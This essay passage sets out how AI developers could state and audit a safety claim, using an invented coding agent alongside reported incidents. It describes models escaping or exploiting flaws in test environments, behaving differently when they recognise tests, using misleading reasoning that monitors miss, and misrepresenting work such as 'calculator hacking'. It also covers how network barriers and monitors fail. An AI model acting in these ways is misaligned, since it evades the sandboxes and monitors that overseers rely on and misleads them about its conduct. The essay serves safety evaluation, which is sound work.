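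Most tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 took place inside Anthropic, but outside testers also found problems. One partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low severity and published it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that few organisations are qualified to audit frontier developers, but notes that in other industries, demand for product testing eventually created enough laboratories to do it. Building that capacity for AI will take time, and a new model comes out every few months.

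More reviewers help only if they make different mistakes. If each of four reviewers has a 50% chance of missing a serious flaw, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all four miss it is about 6%. If they all rely on the same tests and the model recognises those tests, the chance could be close to 50%. Anthropic's August risk report also includes a review by Claude, which may catch mistakes in the argument. But Claude may have the same faults as the models under review because it shares training with them.

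Examining a model's internals provides evidence that doesn't depend only on its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in tests as it did with real users. Outsiders generally can't do this with closed models. They have to rely on the model's behaviour, which is the evidence that test recognition weakens most, while the developer has better tools but is grading its own work. Giving reviewers access to a model's internals would do more for independence than hiring more reviewers to run the same tests.

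Shared faults also change what a long record of safe use can show. If 1,000 buildings each have an independent 1% chance of a dangerous flaw, about ten will probably have one, and engineers may find it in time to check the rest. All copies of an AI model have the same weights, the numbers that training produces. If those weights have a 1% chance of containing a dangerous flaw, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 copies have it and a 99% chance that none does. Running 1,000 copies tests the model in more situations, but it doesn't provide 1,000 independent trials. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also have identical weights, so they are one model with two sets of safeguards.

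Identical copies do have an advantage. Welds in real buildings were often worse than those in laboratories, but a developer can test the exact weights it will release. If it finds a fault in one copy, it knows every other copy has it too, and it can change them all at once.

### Reopening a claim after an event

Within eight months of the Northridge earthquake, Los Angeles suspended its approval of the standard welded joint. AI developers can respond faster than that. They can also rerun an incident with something changed, which engineers can't do with an earthquake or judges with a trial. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5, restarting the model from points in the middle of an incident and changing what it was shown.

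Developers have also begun to look for smaller failures. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an October 9 report on unintended actions by Claude in tests and in the company's own work. *Frontier AI Auditing* traces this practice to industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which study near misses because accidents are too rare to learn from. It advises auditors to check whether a company actively looks for hidden weaknesses, not only whether it has a safety policy.

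But the company that has to reopen the claim usually also decides whether anything has happened. The January 2026 break-in went unnoticed for seven months, and no rule could have reopened a claim during that time. Even after a known incident, a company can decide that its rating was so vague that it still holds. In 1976 Russell Alexander asked what evidence would stop the vaccinations, and he got no answer. Developers should be asked the same kind of question before a release. They could name the events that would suspend a claim, such as any unauthorised entry into an outside system, and let someone outside the company decide whether one had occurred.

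The pace of releases creates a further problem. Anthropic published its full account of the Mythos 5 incidents in September, the same month that it released Mythos 5.1. By then, correcting only the claims about Mythos 5 would have done little good. When a court overrules a precedent, lawyers can search for later rulings that cited it, because judges name the cases they rely on. If developers listed the earlier claims that each new claim relies on, then after an incident with one model they could see which claims about its successors to reopen.

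## What would one AI safety claim look like written this way?

Suppose a developer wants its engineers to use a new model, Model B, as a coding agent that reads files, runs commands and installs software with little supervision. The developer claims that Model B will not enter any outside computer system without permission during the first six months of 2027. The developer, its models and their results are invented, but the studies and incidents cited with them are real.

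The developer expects about a million runs, each of which is one task from start to finish. A large AI company might have far more. OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its own coding agents in five months, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand.

### How far 3,000 clean runs go

Model B has completed 3,000 test runs without entering an outside system or trying to. By the rule of three, it probably does so in fewer than 0.1% of runs. But at a rate of 0.1%, a million runs would include about 1,000 such events. For someone who knows nothing else about Model B, Littlewood and Strigini's reasoning gives a chance of only about 0.3% that the next million runs will all be clean:

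3,001 / 1,003,001 ≈ 0.003

Model B would need an event rate below about one in 9.5 million runs to have a 90% chance of no events in a million runs. Showing this by testing alone would take about 28 million runs without an event.

More realistic tests would help. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* how OpenAI takes real conversations with an older model, removes the last reply and has the new model write its own. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of these simulated ones and at least 98.9% of ordinary tests.

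Coding agents are harder to simulate because an untested model could do damage with real tools. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 sessions from OpenAI staff. When the imitating model had copies of the code and records of past responses, a GPT-5.4 judge could pick out the real session only about half the time. If Model B made no attempt in 120,000 such runs, the upper limit would fall from 1,000 events per million runs to 25.

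Researchers have also tried to predict failures too rare to appear in tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each test prompt is to produce a harmful response, then projects how the highest of these probabilities will rise as the number of prompts grows. The forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many prompts as the researchers had tested, which in theory would extend 3,000 runs to 3 million.

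But *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) reports that for all eleven models studied, this kind of forecast underestimated how often the model would begin a reply with an offensive word. The forecast can also fail badly when the tests lack a rare kind of input that occurs in real use, such as the exercise that led to the Claude Mythos 5 incident.

Two other methods have the same difficulty. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from a deliberately unsafe version of a model and corrects for the difference between the two versions. This takes less computation to estimate how often a given prompt leads to harm, but it doesn't predict which prompts the model will receive. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) puts an upper limit on the chance of a failure that testers have not yet seen. In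 its simplest form, the method assumes inputs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, so the limit would not cover a new kind of task.

### What has to carry the rest

For an entry to happen, Model B must attempt one, the network barrier must let it through, and the live monitor must fail to stop it. Engineers can test the barrier and the monitor by staging attempts, without waiting for Model B to make one. Suppose the tests support upper limits of 0.1% for attempts, 1% for failures of the barrier and 10% for failures of the monitor. The expected number of entries is then at most:

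1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1

This is a great improvement on 1,000, but the chance of having no entries depends on how the barrier fails, even when the average is one entry. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting through, the chance of no entries is about 37%. If there is instead a 1% chance that a configuration error leaves the barrier open for the whole six months, the chance of no entries is about 99%, but the error would lead to about 100 entries.

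The Claude incidents resulted from a configuration error. Hundreds of staged attempts in one correctly configured environment would not have revealed it, so finding such errors requires inspecting many environments. After the incidents, Anthropic found other misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a compromise outside the test environment.

The developer therefore estimates a 7% chance that an unnoticed gap in the barrier will lead to an entry, but only a 3% chance of an entry by any other route. One such route is a flaw in a working barrier, which is how OpenAI's models escaped in July 2026. That leaves a 90% chance of no entry. These figures are judgements, but because they are stated separately, critics can identify which one they dispute.

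### The record

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Model B with its current tools and network settings, doing ordinary software work for company engineers, January 1 to June 30, 2027, up to one million runs. Excludes cybersecurity exercises. |
| Meaning of "enter" | To gain access to an account, machine or data without the owner's permission, or to get code to run there, whatever the model believes about the system. |
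| Standard of proof | Unrestricted use requires at least a 95% chance of no entry and no evidence rated "poor". |
| Earlier model | Model A made 400,000 runs with no known entry. Model B can work alone for 20 hours instead of two, and can install software from the internet. |
| Quality of evidence | Test runs: fair. Network barrier: fair. Monitor: poor. Earlier model: fair. |
| Estimate | 90% chance of no entry. |
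| Confidence | Low. Auditors will inspect every environment in March. If they find no gap (80% likely), the estimate will rise to 95%. If they find one, it will fall to 70%. |
| Dissent | One of three outside raters puts the chance of no entry at 75%, because nobody has tested Model B on 20-hour tasks. |
| Reopening events | Any entry; a gap in the barrier; a new tool; a similar incident at another developer. An outsider decides whether one has occurred. |

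The claim's scope excludes cybersecurity exercises. All four incidents that Anthropic disclosed happened during such exercises, so the claim would have stayed true through all of them. The exclusion is reasonable because the model is told to attack something in those exercises, but the developer needs a separate record for them.

The definition of "enter" also has to settle awkward cases in advance, and here it includes two of them. In the first, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 knew its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. In the second, Mythos 5's malicious package ran on 15 systems that the model had not specifically targeted.

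The developer also cannot settle the claim by waiting for complaints. When Anthropic contacted the affected organisations, the first two it reached had not noticed anything. An outsider should search the network logs after June 30 and publish the result by a fixed date.

The scope is also limited to the current tools and settings. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a stricter statistical test cannot by itself constrain what someone does to a system after testing ends.

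Model A's clean record would support an upper limit of about eight entries per million runs for Model B only if the two behaved alike. Real models are hard to rank because the order can change with the test. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, Claude Sonnet 5 took a severely harmful action in 12% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In ordinary coding tasks, Sonnet 5 tried to escape its test environment in 26% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. The second test is closer to this claim, and the developer should say which test it is using before it sees the results.

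The confidence entry shows how far one piece of evidence could move the estimate. Readers can also check it for consistency, because the two possible new estimates, weighted by their chances, must average to the current one:

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%

A developer's confidence in a risk estimate can change while the estimate stays the same. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research "low" but was noticeably less confident in that rating, because its best tests had become too easy for its models.

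Developers have published something close to the dissent entry. Bowman and colleagues released their 2025 report with reviews by an internal team and by METR. Both reviews accepted the risk rating but doubted parts of the evidence. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that its researchers had sometimes disagreed about the incidents, including about what it means for a model to hold a belief. Readers would have learned more if the company had said what each side thought.

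The last reopening event has already proved useful. Anthropic began searching its own records two days after OpenAI disclosed its incident. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests the day the search began and had found three incidents by the next day, even though their causes differed from that of OpenAI's incident.

### Keeping the ratings honest

The engineers' ratings drifted toward "good", so this developer publishes its criteria before testing begins and has outsiders apply them. Evidence that doesn't meet the criteria for "fair" is rated "poor".

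| Evidence | "Good" requires | "Fair" requires | What the raters found | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test runs | 100,000 simulated real sessions | 1,000 realistic runs | 3,000 realistic runs | Fair |
| Network barrier | Inspection of every environment | Inspection of a random sample | No gap in 50 of 200 environments | Fair |
| Monitor | Stops 95% of staged attempts, including some with misleading reasoning | Stops 80% of the same mix | Stopped 90%, but none had misleading reasoning | Poor |
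| Earlier model | Tests of every known difference | Tests of at least one major difference | Tests of software installation but not of 20-hour tasks | Fair |

The barrier is rated only "fair" because a random sample of 50 would miss a single faulty environment 75% of the time. The monitor is rated "poor", despite stopping 90% of the staged attempts, because nobody has tested it against misleading reasoning like Mythos 5's. The staged attempts should also resemble Model B's own behaviour, because a safeguard can work much better on one model than on another. One Anthropic safeguard would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions during its incident but only 7% of an unreleased research model's.

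Outside raters can agree with a conclusion and still find the evidence for it inadequate. In May 2026 METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had the report to go on. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", a mistake that someone reading only the summary could not have caught.

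Raters need good access to find such things. METR's agreement to investigate the Claude incidents gives it an initial eight weeks and records from outside the incident period, and allows employees to share confidential information with it.

The developer may gather just enough evidence to meet fixed criteria. The raters are therefore allowed to lower a rating for a reason nobody foresaw, but not to raise one.

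### What a poor rating changes

There is no numerical margin to enlarge, so the developer decides before testing that one "poor" rating will bring three restrictions. The developer will allow at most 100,000 runs, limit each run to two hours, and require an engineer to approve each connection to a new outside address.

The approvals help make up for the monitor's uncertain reliability, although engineers may start to approve requests without reading them. The time limit restricts Model B to tasks of the lengths Model A has already handled. Based on the 3,000 tests, the smaller number of runs lowers the upper limit on events from 1,000 to 100. There is no evidence that 100,000 runs is the right number, but the developer chose it before knowing which number would be convenient.

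The 90% estimate was for a million runs without these restrictions, so restricted use needs its own estimate. If six months of restricted use pass without an entry, the developer cannot say that its original claim came true.

### Scoring ten smaller claims

Even if the developer allowed unrestricted use, one result in June would be weak evidence of whether its 90% claims can be trusted. The developer can build a track record sooner by making smaller claims that outsiders settle within three months. The results here are invented too.

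| Claim | Stated chance | True? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors find no gap in the network barrier | 80% | No | 0.64 |
| Auditors find every required safeguard switched on | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| Outsiders find no attempted entry that the company missed | 70% | No | 0.49 |
| The monitor stops at least 80% of unseen staged attempts | 70% | No | 0.49 |
| Model B attempts fewer than 20 entries | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
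| Engineers report no attempt that the monitor missed | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| False reports of finished work stay below twice the forecast rate | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| Model B gives up on at least 95% of impossible tasks in an unseen test | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| It tries to leave its test environment in under 2% of unseen coding tasks | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| It mistakes under 20% of simulated real sessions for tests | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |

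The stated chances add up to 7.8, and seven claims were true, so the developer looks fairly well calibrated. Its Brier score is 0.198, barely better than the 0.21 it would have got by answering 70% every time. Ten results are also too few to be sure, because a developer whose claims came true only 60% of the time would still get at least seven out of ten about 38% of the time. A company that released a model every twelve weeks, with ten claims for each, would have more than forty results within a year.

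The average score doesn't show that all three failures concerned the company's own safeguards and searches. The Next Web's report of filters that stayed off for eleven months suggests that the second claim on the list is hard enough to include, though it may look too easy.

Incident counts need strict rules. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which rates public reports of AI misbehaviour, scores any report without a transcript as zero and tells raters to choose the lower score when in doubt. These rules suit a study of trends, but they would favour a developer that had predicted few incidents. Deliberate tests can also distort a count. OpenAI's monitor raised about 1,000 moderate alerts in five months, many of them triggered by staff testing it.

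### Published attempts at scoring

Such scoring is still rare in AI safety. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that safety tests typically report a single figure with no range of uncertainty, and that none of the tests it surveyed gave a calibrated measure of risk.

Williams and colleagues have come closest, in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). They forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 ways, and fixed the forecasts before looking at the results from real use. But they had updated their method after the model's release, so the forecasts were not quite made in advance. Across their forecasts for several models, the typical error was a factor of 1.5.

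The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. They blame most of their largest errors on differences between the simulation and real use.

They also compared their method with assuming nothing would change from the previous model. Their forecasts were better for 11 of the 20 behaviours but no better overall. Among behaviours whose rate had changed by at least half, their forecasts were better for 8 of 11. A developer scoring its own claims should make the same comparison, because predicting no change is easy and often right.

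*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) scored a model's probability estimates directly, though the estimates were about its ability and not its safety. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 mathematical conjectures that it estimated it had at least an even chance of solving, gave each a probability of success and then tried them all. The model chose its own questions, which a developer should not be allowed to do when scoring its own safety claims.

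### Why a good score may not carry over

The best evidence on this point comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and skilled forecasters made predictions about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers are known so far. The forecasters' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. Their short-term scores therefore give little help in choosing whose long-term estimates to believe, though this doesn't show that the accurate forecasters are wrong about the long term.

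Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat a "no change" rule, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A developer that always predicts that nothing will go wrong can likewise score very well before its first disaster.

The Brier score makes this worse, because it gives little credit for skill with rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 questions about events with a 5% chance and 50 about events with even odds. A forecaster who is perfect on the rare events but only guesses on the others scores 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but is somewhat better than guessing on the others gets a better score, about 0.10. The developer should therefore score its claims about rare events separately, although it will need many more such claims to learn anything.

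The large claim about Model B also can't be settled with the methods that settle the small ones. OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. For a 90% chance of a million clean runs, the behaviour would have to be nearly fifty times rarer than that per run, and rarer still per message when a run contains many messages.

The large claim still depends directly on some of the small ones. When the auditors found a gap in March, the developer had to lower its estimate to 70%, as it had said it would. The monitor also failed its new test, so its rating stayed "poor" and the restrictions remained. Model B's good result on unseen coding tasks didn't change the estimate, because nobody had said beforehand how much it should.
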